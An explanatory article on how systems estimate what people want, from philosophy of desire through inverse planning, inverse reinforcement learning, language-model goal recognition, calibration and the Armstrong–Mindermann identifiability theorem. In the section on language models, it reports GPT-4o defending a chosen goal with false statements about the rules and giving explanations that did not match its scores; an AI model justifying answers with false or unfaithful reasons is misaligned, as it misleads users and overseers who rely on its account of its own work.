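# Inferring human desires from behaviour, speech and brain signals: methods, deception and privacy

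## What a desire is and why a system would estimate one

Desire inference means estimating what a person wants from their actions, speech, brain activity or answers to questions. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. AI researchers study how to make computers do it because any system that acts for someone relies on a guess about what that person wants, even if its builders never wrote the guess down. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that runs on an ordinary desktop computer. It continuously takes screenshots and uses them to update a description of what the user knows, believes and prefers.

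For example, at six on a weekday evening, Ruth tells the assistant on her work computer that she wants to work late. Her voice is slow and flat. In the past hour she has opened and closed the same holiday site four times without booking anything.

The apparently conflicting signals may come from different mental states. Ruth believes her report is due tomorrow. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and hers is wrong if the client has moved the deadline. A desire is a state that disposes a person to bring something about, and she probably has several: to finish the report, to please her manager, and to spend a week by the sea. An intention is a settled plan to act, and hers is to stay at her desk until ten. She was most likely reporting this intention when she said "want". Staying serves her desire to finish but goes against her desire to stop. Her flat voice may come from an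 emotion, such as dread, or from a bad night's sleep.

A preference ranks one option above another, such as finishing tonight over finishing tomorrow morning. If a person is minimally rational, decision theorists can use a large enough set of her pairwise preferences to derive numbers for how strongly she prefers each thing to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) credits this result to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

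### Direction of fit

Philosophers separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is at fault if it doesn't match the world, but a desire isn't, because it aims to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record.

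A desire works like the shopping list. If Ruth wants a week by the sea while she is sitting in an office, her desire is not false. A desire is therefore a non-cognitive state, a mental state that does not aim to describe the world truly. But the statement "Ruth wants a week by the sea" is a description, and it can be wrong. An estimator, meaning a system that turns signals from a person into probabilities over what the person wants, deals only in such descriptions. Like the detective, it tries to describe someone else accurately, but its job is harder because it has to infer the list from the purchases, and some of the purchases were not on the list.

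Some philosophers doubt this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on whether direction of fit is normative (what ought to conform to what) or causal (what tends to cause what). Lauria and Deonna count it among the "dogmas" about desire they ask readers to scrutinize. Some philosophers hold that desiring a thing is just believing it is good. If so, a desire can be mistaken in the way a belief can, and someone could argue Ruth out of hers.

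### Three accounts of desire, and what each makes of the evidence

The most widely held account treats a desire as a disposition to act. In its more careful version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes tics, since a tendency to stutter is not a desire to stutter. It also means that behaviour is evidence of desire only in combination with what the person believes. If Ruth thinks the holiday site is where her firm books business trips, her four visits mean something different. The account still does not fit every case. Dennis Stampe gives the example of a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way without wanting to fault. Some desires, such as the desire never to have been born, are for things that no action could bring about.

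On a rival account, a desire is a feeling of attraction, meaning a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems that one has the thing and displeasure when it seems that one does not. The best evidence of Ruth's desires would then be her face, her voice and what she says she feels. Galen Strawson argued for this view partly by considering people whose neurological injuries might leave them able to feel but with no disposition to act. They would still seem to have desires, and an estimator that used only behaviour would miss all of them. T. M. Scanlon's variant ties desire to attention, in that the thought of the thing keeps coming back in a favourable light. Visiting four times without booking fits that description rather well.

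Timothy Schroeder places desire in the brain's reward system, the circuitry that releases dopamine. He holds that wanting something means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If he is right, the best evidence of a desire would come from brain recordings, or perhaps from changes in a person's habits over time. His theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which many people find hard to accept.

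A builder does not have to pick one, because holistic accounts attribute a desire to anyone who shows enough of these features. This gives a reason for combining signals. It also helps with a problem common to all estimators, which is that the signs of a desire can vary while the desire stays the same. A parent may do less for a child when sleepy or low without caring any less about the child. Ruth's tiredness may weaken every sign that she wants the report finished. Some desires give no sign for weeks, so a month without visits to the holiday site would be weak evidence that she had stopped wanting a holiday.

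### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that persuaded them to abandon the view, once common among neuroscientists, that dopamine produces pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human infants do, so researchers can measure liking without words. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum, a region central to reward, never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet they showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when experimenters infused it into their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

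So the pull towards a thing and the pleasure of having it can occur separately. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls the pull "wanting", in quotation marks, and describes it as a temporary peak that a cue often sets off. He distinguishes it from cognitive wanting, the desire for a goal based on what a person remembers and expects. Ruth's visits could be cue-driven "wanting", if an advert for the site keeps appearing on her screen, or they could equally be planning. Her visits wouldn't establish whether she would enjoy the week once she got there in either case.

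*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the split between wanting and liking as only apparent. It sets out Rolls's theory, in which the same specification of a reward explains both working to get it and the emotion on receiving it. The dopamine-depleted rats are strong evidence for separating wanting from liking, but they are an extreme case, and Berridge himself says that "wanting" and considered desire normally go together. In ordinary circumstances, clicks are probably a fair guide to what a person would choose on reflection, but they are a worse guide in addiction or when someone has designed the cues to produce clicks.

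### What a system could align with

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people would have them act. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that the purpose built into a machine had better be the one "which we really desire". But desire is only one of the things a builder could aim at, and researchers often fail to distinguish between them. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 400 papers and found that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that they still rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. The problem is partly technical, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, treats a judgment that expresses a moral commitment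 exactly like one that expresses a passing taste.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six targets. Applied to Ruth, they come out like this.

| Target | The system does | What it would have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | The literal meaning of her words |
| Expressed intentions | what she means it to do | What "work late" covers: which task, until when, whether to hold her calls |
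| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | A ranking of work, rest and travel that would explain her hours and her clicks |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | Which of her beliefs are false, and what she would choose without them |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | Her health, finances and relationships, plus a theory of what makes a life go well |
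| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Moral beliefs, hers or her society's, and how they weigh her claims against other people's |

A system that follows instructions literally soon does things its user didn't intend. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". A system can avoid this by acting on the intention behind the words, but that requires a good grasp of language and custom. Intentions are also incomplete, because people make partial plans and fill in the details as they go, a point Gabriel takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Ruth, for example, has not decided what she will do at eight o'clock when she is hungry.

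The advantage of revealed preferences is that the data exist. But many different sets of desires would explain the same behaviour. Behaviour also doesn't show what people want in situations they rarely face, especially emergencies. And people who have had little often adapt by wanting less. If Ruth has worked late for ten years and no longer expects to have free evenings, her record will show a strong preference for work.

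Nobody can observe informed preferences, so a system's builder has to derive them by correcting observed preferences, and the builder chooses which corrections to make. These corrections don't remove harmful desires, since a person can be fully informed, reason well about how to get what she wants, and still want to hurt herself or somebody else.

Estimating interests instead of desires is less safe than it looks, because theories disagree about what interests are. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts hedonic theories, on which well-being is happiness, with conative theories, on which it is the satisfaction of desires, including informed desires and the desires people wish they had. The difference matters in practice because people can want things they don't like. A system that estimates what a person wants and treats the result as their well-being has adopted a conative theory, even if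 its developers don't realize it.

Gabriel prefers values, expressed as principles that combine user direction with limits on harm. He also argues that no amount of data about what people choose or believe can establish what a system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. If he is right, even a perfect estimate of Ruth's desires would not settle whether the assistant should act on them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly during the interaction. An assistant that shows Ruth a beach every time she opens her browser may create the desire it reports.

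### Why asking is not always enough

Asking Ruth what she wants is often the right choice, but every question takes time she has just said she needs, and her answers may be vague. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, note that people often struggle to put their needs or motives into words even when asked, and they built a system that infers motives from records of computer use. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave its statements 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for those of an earlier method that stays closer to the observed facts. They rated the new system's statements lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this a sacrifice of accuracy, but a builder might reasonably worry about it, because a wrong statement about why Ruth works late could do more damage than a dull one about which program she has open.

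People can also be wrong about what they want. In a study that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They insisted that both were placebo and that they were sampling the two equally, but the record showed them choosing the cocaine. Berridge also describes thirsty volunteers who saw happy faces flashed too briefly to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink than volunteers who had seen neutral faces, and offered more money for it, though their mood ratings did not change. These laboratory results show that Ruth's word cannot be the final test of what she wants in every case, but not that she is wrong about whether she would like a holiday.

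Or she may be lying. Her employer owns the computer and might read the transcript, so she has good reason to say she wants to work late.

### The task in order

1. Choose the target before collecting anything, because each target needs different data. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, ask for several at once: immediate desires, read neither too literally nor too liberally, then final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. For Ruth, autonomy would mean helping her work late because that is her decision. Concern for her well-being might add a word about how tired she sounds.

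2. Collect signals, including some that no sensor picks up. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, built a system called Tempo that infers long-term goals from screenshots. It starts with twelve questions about the user's roles, routines and sources of stress, since such circumstances are hard to read off a screen.

3. Estimate, and keep more than one candidate alive. The same action can serve many goals, and Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or a better model cannot always tell them apart. Ruth may be working late to clear her desk before a holiday, in which case her words and her clicks never conflicted.

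4. Check the estimate against something other than the data that produced it. Tempo shows users its list of goals and lets them rewrite it. Fourteen people used it for a week and rated the goals 1.25 for accuracy on a scale from −3 to 3. The yardstick there is self-report, so any mistake that a user shared with the system would have passed.

5. Decide whether to act or ask. Take some invented figures: the estimator gives a probability of 0.7 that Ruth wants quiet, and muting her messages saves her two minutes if that is right and costs her one if it is wrong. Muting at once gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 minutes on average. Asking first removes the error but costs half a minute every time, so it gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.9. Muting wins, narrowly. With a non-refundable flight in place of the muted messages, the cost of a mistake swamps everything else and the assistant should ask. Published guidance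 runs along similar lines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects models to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects in the real world, and Askell and Carlsmith want questions where the ambiguity is genuine but count needless ones as a fault.

6. Limit what the system keeps. This comes last in the list, but the builder has to settle it at the point of collection. Tempo discards screenshots that contain identifying details, or that the user would not expect it to draw on, before it infers any goals from them. Ruth's assistant needs to remember that she wants no interruptions until ten. It has no need to store how tired she sounded, least of all on her employer's machine.

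## Estimating goals from behaviour

Inverse planning infers a person's goals from their actions by working out which goals would have led a planner to take those actions. Suppose Ruth gets hungry at work and turns into a corridor with the kitchen at one end and the lift at the other. A colleague watching her could guess within a few steps whether she was fetching supper or going home, and inverse planning is a formal version of that guess. A goal is narrower than a desire because it is the outcome someone is pursuing at the moment. Ruth may be walking to the kitchen for supper while still wanting a week by the sea.

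### Inverse planning in five steps

1. List the candidate goals. Call the kitchen A and the lift B.

2. Give each goal a prior, which is its probability before anyone has seen her move. With nothing else to go on, each gets 0.5.

3. For each goal, predict what she would do if she had it. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often, but not always. In symbols, P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value). The left side is the probability of an action given a goal, ∝ means "is proportional to", and value measures how well the action serves the goal. β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a mistake.

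4. Compare the predictions with what she did.

5. Update by Bayes' rule: P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal). Multiply each goal's prior by the probability of her actual steps under that goal, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one.

Suppose Ruth starts between the kitchen and the lift, five steps from each, and keeps moving, so every step towards one is a step away from the other. The value of a step is minus the distance then left to the goal. A step towards the kitchen leaves her four steps from it, and a step the other way leaves her six. With β = 1, someone heading for the kitchen steps towards it with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) = 0.88. Someone heading for the lift takes the same step with probability 0.12. Since the priors are equal, after one step towards the kitchen the probability that she is heading there is 88%. A second step towards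 the kitchen multiplies the odds by another 7.4.

| Steps towards A | Probability of A if β = 1 | Probability of A if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |

The same two steps therefore justify near certainty under one assumption about Ruth's rationality but only a tentative guess under another. A builder can't determine from the steps alone which column to use, though the right-hand one may be more accurate if she is tired and wanders. The result also depends on the prior. If she ate an hour ago and the kitchen starts at a probability of 20%, one step at β = 1 raises it only to 65%.

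### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ruth may care about more than reaching her destination. For example, she may take a longer route to avoid passing her manager's open door. Inverse reinforcement learning can represent this because it estimates a reward function, a numerical description of how much an agent values each state or action. A goal is the special case in which only one place has a reward. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, works out how someone with those rewards would act in every situation, compares this with her recorded behaviour, and revises the rewards. Bayesian versions keep a probability for each candidate reward function and update it as in the corridor example. However, it is impossible to separate what a person values from how well she plans using behaviour alone.

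The method also takes a lot of computation, because it has to solve a separate planning problem for each candidate goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a small computer maze with three possible goals. A standard Bayesian version took 3,326 seconds to start up and still had no usable predictions.

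They also object that noisy rationality treats each mistake as an isolated slip, although people can make a bad plan and then carry it out quite competently. If Ruth takes three steps towards the kitchen and three back, the formula's estimate returns to 50%, as if she had dithered. A colleague would more likely think she had forgotten something.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model mistakes as a result of limited planning. In their model, a person looks ahead a limited number of moves, starts on whatever partial plan looks promising, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The inference algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When it observes a new action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action.

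In the maze, an agent collects single-use keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent wastes its first key on a door near the blue gem and fails to reach the gem, but the algorithm still infers that the agent wants it. Three quarters of the way through each run, the algorithm ranked the correct gem first 74% of the time, compared with 33% for the standard baseline, which was no better than chance. A second baseline reached 80%, but it needed the agent's whole path in advance and so could not be used live.

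Many of those runs came from the same planner that the algorithm assumes, which inflates its accuracy. A fairer test used five people, who produced 30 runs each. The algorithm picked the right goal in 79% of their maze runs and in 73% of runs on a word-building task with five candidates. Eight other people watched ten runs and guessed the goals. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with their guesses at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.51 for the baseline that knew the path.

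### Sixty people and a pile of blocks

Eight judges is a very small sample. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, November 2026) reported a comparison with 60, after excluding 23 of the 83 people recruited because their answers to repeated questions disagreed. Each person completed 36 trials with pictures of coloured blocks. In some trials, a hand was picking up one or two blocks, and the person rated on a slider which of two finished arrangements the builder was aiming for. In the others, the person saw the start and the finish and rated which of two first moves the builder had made.

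The model, GenEA, has a simulated body that reaches for blocks slightly inaccurately in a world with gravity. It gives the goals equal priors and makes each plan's probability proportional to exp(−κ × cost), where the cost is the kinetic energy of the movements. This is the corridor formula with effort in place of distance and κ in place of β. Across goal and action trials, the model's preferences correlated with people's at 0.88. The same planner without the physics, simple rules such as counting the blocks left to move, and OpenAI's GPT-5 all did significantly worse. GenEA still did better than the physics-free planner after changes to the cost function and to κ.

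In one group of trials, people and the GenEA model both favoured one finished arrangement when a single hand lifted the green block. When two hands each lifted a block from the same starting pile, both arrangements became plausible, and people's ratings and the model's estimates both moved to the middle. GenEA also predicted hesitation to some extent, as people answered faster when it strongly favoured one option (a correlation of −0.54).

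This is good evidence that people do something like inverse planning, but weaker evidence that a system built this way would be right about anyone's goals, because the standard was other people's guesses, which can all be wrong in the same way. GenEA also starts with the exact position of every block, whereas a vision model like GPT-5 has to work that out from a picture, so the comparison was not quite even.

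### Language models as goal recognisers

For GenEA, someone had to specify the body, the blocks and the possible moves. A language model already encodes rough knowledge of what people do in kitchens and offices, so one shortcut is to give it the candidate goals and the actions and ask which goal fits best.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well four models could infer a goal from observed actions in four standard planning problems, ranging from stacking blocks to loading trucks. Each prompt contained the rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, in order but with gaps. The model had to give each goal a probability, with no examples to learn from. The paper compared the models with a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include.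 This method picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied for the top score. Precision divided that credit by the number of tied goals, so a model that gave every goal the same score would get little credit for precision. Each cell below gives accuracy, then precision, averaged over all problems.

| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
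|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% / 39% | 67% / 28% | 47% / 15% | 44% / 16% | 3% / 3% |
| 50% | 69% / 64% | 77% / 54% | 45% / 32% | 36% / 23% | 7% / 6% |
| 100% | 99% / 89% | 97% / 94% | 79% / 66% | 45% / 32% | 25% / 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, appears to beat the landmark method when few actions are visible, but it did so by naming almost five possible goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. When it saw the full plan, it was about as good as the landmark method and its answers were more precise. GPT-4o's final score was no better than its first, despite ten times the evidence. GPT-5.4's score dropped to 37% when it saw 30% of the actions and recovered only after it saw more. Qwen often returned an empty answer.

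The models did worst when an action fit several goals. If a printer next to Ruth's kitchen is added to the list, then with equal priors and β = 1, one step in that direction gives the kitchen 47%, the printer 47% and the lift 6%. The step is good evidence against the lift but does not distinguish the kitchen from the printer. Gusmão and colleagues found GPT-4o choosing a single goal in such cases and defending the choice with false statements about the rules. GPT-5.4 once correctly narrowed the list to four candidates, including the right one, and then chose just one. At other times the models named far too many goals, so a builder cannot fix this just by lowering the models' confidence.

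Accuracy also suffered for goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour whichever came first. Shuffling the goals and averaging the answers would reduce this position effect. The stated reasons often had little to do with the scores. GPT-4o would name a block as decisive but give scores that did not reflect it. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided them. Asking for the reasoning first might help, though the study did not try it. None of the four models is current, so the percentages are probably out of date, but a builder can easily rerun these checks on a new model.

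### Hybrids

Another option is to use the language model only for step 3, predicting what a person would do if she had a given goal. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues built such a hybrid in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (August 2026). A person and a robot arm build a structure together from nine pieces, but each knows only how it should look from their own side. For every view the person might have, the language model lists the moves she would plausibly make. A second call to the model compares those lists with her actual moves, and the results serve as P(actions | goal) in a Bayes-style update, which avoids solving a planning problem for every goal.

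The candidates were the three views that participants could receive and one decoy that nobody had. Each started with a probability of 0.25, and the average probability of the true view rose at both of the updates that a typical game allowed. Five graduate students finished in an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 with an otherwise identical robot that did not estimate their goal. A third robot, trained by playing cooperative games with another program that was also learning, averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five students gave up on it in frustration, so that average is not a completion time. In simulation, two programs trained this way had finished every game.

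The design is sensible, but a gap of 1.2 steps among five people could easily be due to chance. Mangalindan and colleagues also list calibrated uncertainty as future work. The language model's compatibility scores look like probabilities, but nobody has shown that they are calibrated.

### Video and movement traces

In the planning problems and the building game, the system received a clean record of actions. But a camera provides only pixels, so a human or a program must first identify what the person in the video is doing.

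Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, estimate people's goals using two vision-language models, which take in video as well as text. The first generates candidate goals from a clip, and the second selects the most likely one. They tested the second on IntentQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about why people in videos do what they do. It scored 85%, compared with 58% for the best earlier system and 78% for people.

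This does not mean that the system reads intentions better than people do. The dataset supplied five possible answers, which reveal a lot even without the videos. A GPT model that never saw the videos scored 52%, where guessing would give 20%. When Rahimi and colleagues removed the options and had the full two-stage system write its own answer, it performed poorly, scoring below a single untrained model of the same family on all four measures of similarity to the reference answer on the test set. Two of those measures count shared words and give low scores to correct answers that use different words, but the system also scored lower on the measures of meaning. The system also assumes that the people in the videos aren't deceiving anyone or attempting the impossible.

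Movement traces contain less information than video because they record only a series of positions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulated pedestrians moving around a map with 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had stable preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. One estimator used inverse planning, with the pedestrian's past visits as the prior and β tuned on separate data. The other was a neural network that first estimated the pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then used those to predict the destination.

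Halfway along the route, inverse planning identified the right destination 35% of the time and the network 36%. Past visits alone gave 12%, and chance would give 4%. By the end of the route, inverse planning had reached 93% and the network 56%. Inverse planning did better partly because it assumes people take nearly the shortest path, as the simulated pedestrians did. Real pedestrians also make detours, for example to look in shop windows. The network doesn't need a specified model of how people walk, but it was trained on labels for what each pedestrian wanted and believed, which real location data don't include.

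The network inferred beliefs poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.33 for identifying which places a pedestrian thought were closed. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Removing the part of the network that inferred beliefs changed its accuracy about destinations by less than one percentage point. So a model can predict where someone is going tolerably well even if it is poor at inferring why.

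### Computer use

A person's screen reveals more about their goals than their movement through a corridor does, but the possible goals are harder to list. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* describes a system that works without such a list. A language model writes statements about the user in plain English and gives each one a confidence. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "is invited to a friend's wedding" gets 1.0 because the invitation states it, while "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 because it is only inferred. Each statement also has a rate at which it goes out of date. When new screenshots arrive, the system retrieves related statements and revises them. This resembles Bayesian updating, but the model writes each confidence directly instead of calculating it from an explicit prior and likelihood.

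Eighteen people judged the statements that the system drew from their recent email. They rated 76% as accurate overall and 100% of those with the highest confidence. Five people then let it monitor their screens for five days, with similar results. This is encouraging, because a system with reliable confidence scores can withhold statements that are likely to be wrong. But the average gives easy statements, such as "Is viewing comments from an advisor", the same weight as harder ones about what the person wants, which would matter more to Ruth.

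Several later systems address the narrower question of whether the user wants help now. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test built on real screen recordings, covers this in its first stage and inferring the user's intent in its second. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests whether systems can predict the user's next goals from a stream of screenshots and a profile that includes socio-economic status. In terms of the corridor example, the profile is a prior, and it will mislead the system about anyone who is unlike others of the same income. Socio-economic status is also private information that the user may not have meant to share.

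*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that learns from users' reactions. Every few seconds, Coco records what the user is doing, estimates their immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. It treats an offer as right if the user accepts it and wrong if the user dismisses it. From those signals alone, Coco could learn that never offering help is the safest policy. It therefore also searches its records for times when it offered no help and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI system.

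Over a week with ten users, Coco's F1 score for these decisions rose from a low 0.199 to 0.515. The score measures only timing. Coco could still interrupt Ruth at the wrong moment when it knows exactly what she is writing, or offer help at a good moment while misunderstanding what she is doing.

### Where the list of goals comes from

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so a goal that isn't listed gets none. If Ruth is going to see a colleague whose room is just short of the kitchen, two steps in that direction still give the kitchen 98%. A simple safeguard is to add an entry for "something else", under which she is equally likely to step either way. Suppose it has a prior of 0.1 and the other two goals have 0.45 each. With β = 1, two steps towards the kitchen give the kitchen 92% and "something else" 7%. If she then walks the two steps back, "something else"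 rises to 39%, which is a reasonable signal that the list is wrong.

A language model can write a list of possible goals and revise it along the way. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot called BALI that does this. A simulated cook states a vague preference, such as something sweet for breakfast, and starts on one of 30 recipes that the robot has never seen. Over 967 sessions, BALI's top guess was right at 57.5% of time steps, and its top three guesses included the right recipe at 98%. A version that used only the cook's actions got 50% and 87%.

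Ghose and colleagues also gave the robot the list of 30 recipes, which raised its first-guess accuracy to only 63%. When they added a bank of the different ways to cook each recipe, accuracy rose to 68%, and to 95% once the robot could also ask questions. Builders with limited time may do better to find out how people pursue each goal than to make the list of goals longer.

### When to stop watching and ask

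In BALI, the robot decides when to ask a question by measuring its uncertainty about the cook's goal as entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one goal has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks when H, as a share of this maximum, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't question the cook too often.

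For example, the system might ask Ruth where she is going whenever its uncertainty is above 30% of the maximum. With β = 1, 53% of the maximum uncertainty remains after her first step, so the system would ask, but only 13% remains after her second, so it would not. With β = 0.2, 89% remains after two steps, and the system would still ask. The assumption about her rationality therefore affects how often the system interrupts her.

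BALI chooses a question by calculating how much each one would reduce the entropy, averaged over the possible answers. For example, "Warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a parfait. Without a recipe list, asking about two questions per session raised its first-guess accuracy from 57.5% to 75%, or to 79% with a larger language model. With the list but no bank of cooking methods, questions raised accuracy from 63% to 64%. It is odd that, after asking questions, the robot was less accurate with the list than without it, unless free-text guesses are easier to mark as correct. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. The only trials with real people were three demonstrations, in which the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of processing at each step.

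The rule depends on how uncertain the robot is but not on how bad a mistake would be, so a builder should combine it with the kind of calculation used to decide whether to mute Ruth's messages.

### How to test calibration

An estimator is calibrated if the things it rates as 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. To test this, a builder needs cases where the true goal becomes known afterwards. In the corridor, the builder can see where Ruth ends up. On a screen, the builder usually has to ask her, and it is safer to do so before she sees the system's guess, since a plausible guess may sway her. The block study measured agreement with other observers, which can't replace either kind of evidence.

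The builder then groups the forecasts by their stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Suppose people in the corridor behave as if β were 0.2, while the system assumes 1. Its forecasts of 88% will come true about 60% of the time, and its forecasts of 98% about 69%. Fifty cases of each would be enough to reveal an error that large. The builder can then refit β on cases with known goals and check again on new ones. A language model that writes its own confidences has no β to refit, but the builder can replace each stated figure with the share of forecasts at that figure that came true in the test.

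Calibration can look fine on average but be poor for a particular person or moment. If the system is too cautious about people who walk straight to the lift and too sure about people who wander, the two errors may cancel in the totals. Checking calibration separately for early and late guesses, and for each user with enough data, can reveal such differences. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that estimate their own uncertainty, suggests also recording how often and when the assistant interrupted, what its wrong actions led to, and how easily the user could correct it.

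## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A builder can check a guess about where Ruth is walking by seeing where she ends up. A guess about what she wants is harder to check, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of desires, beliefs and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot identify the right combination, however much behaviour they see, without assuming something about how people make mistakes.

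### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives her policy, p(R) = π, which is what she would do in every situation. An observer sees only π and has to infer R from it.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. It is implausible that a human brain works this way, but behaviour alone cannot rule it out.

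Suppose Ruth picks salad in the canteen every day. Here are three explanations that fit her choices perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes salad and chooses well | 1 for what she picks, 0 for the rest | Takes the highest reward | Order her salad |
| She hates salad and reliably chooses what she hates | −1 for what she picks, 0 for the rest | Takes the lowest reward | Order her anything else |
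| She wants nothing and simply acts this way | 0 for everything | Picks salad whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |

Liking salad is probably the right explanation for lunch, but Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same kind of explanation to everything a person does. Every action Ruth takes then gets a reward of 1, which implies that she wanted to leave her umbrella on the train. As an account of her whole life, this is as absurd as the other two explanations, which is why they call all three degenerate.

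Asking her doesn't settle whether she likes salad, because her answer is more behaviour to explain. Someone who hated salad but reliably did the opposite of what served her would also say "I like salad."

A system that acts on its estimate could make a serious mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much worse a course of action does than the best one available. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Ruth's behaviour can't exclude that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour under some planner.

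### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

The theorem assumes that the observer knows Ruth's complete policy, including what she would do in situations she has never faced. He can already predict her every action, so observing another year of her lunches would teach him nothing new.

Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to deal with. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards would change neither her choices nor the order of her preferences, so it does no harm. Watching someone in different surroundings can remove other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a person's rewards up to a constant. But the proof holds only if we already know how the person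 turns rewards into choices. If their mistakes are unknown too, each new environment only adds more behaviour for the three explanations to fit.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ruth's behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that predict her behaviour become such a program once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million characters. But each degenerate explanation is just the million-character program with a few lines added, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

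A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than a program that only reproduces it, because the explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment the number was the last digits of each participant's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that reproduces a participant's behaviour contains the prices she would pay, but not what the chocolate is really worth to her.

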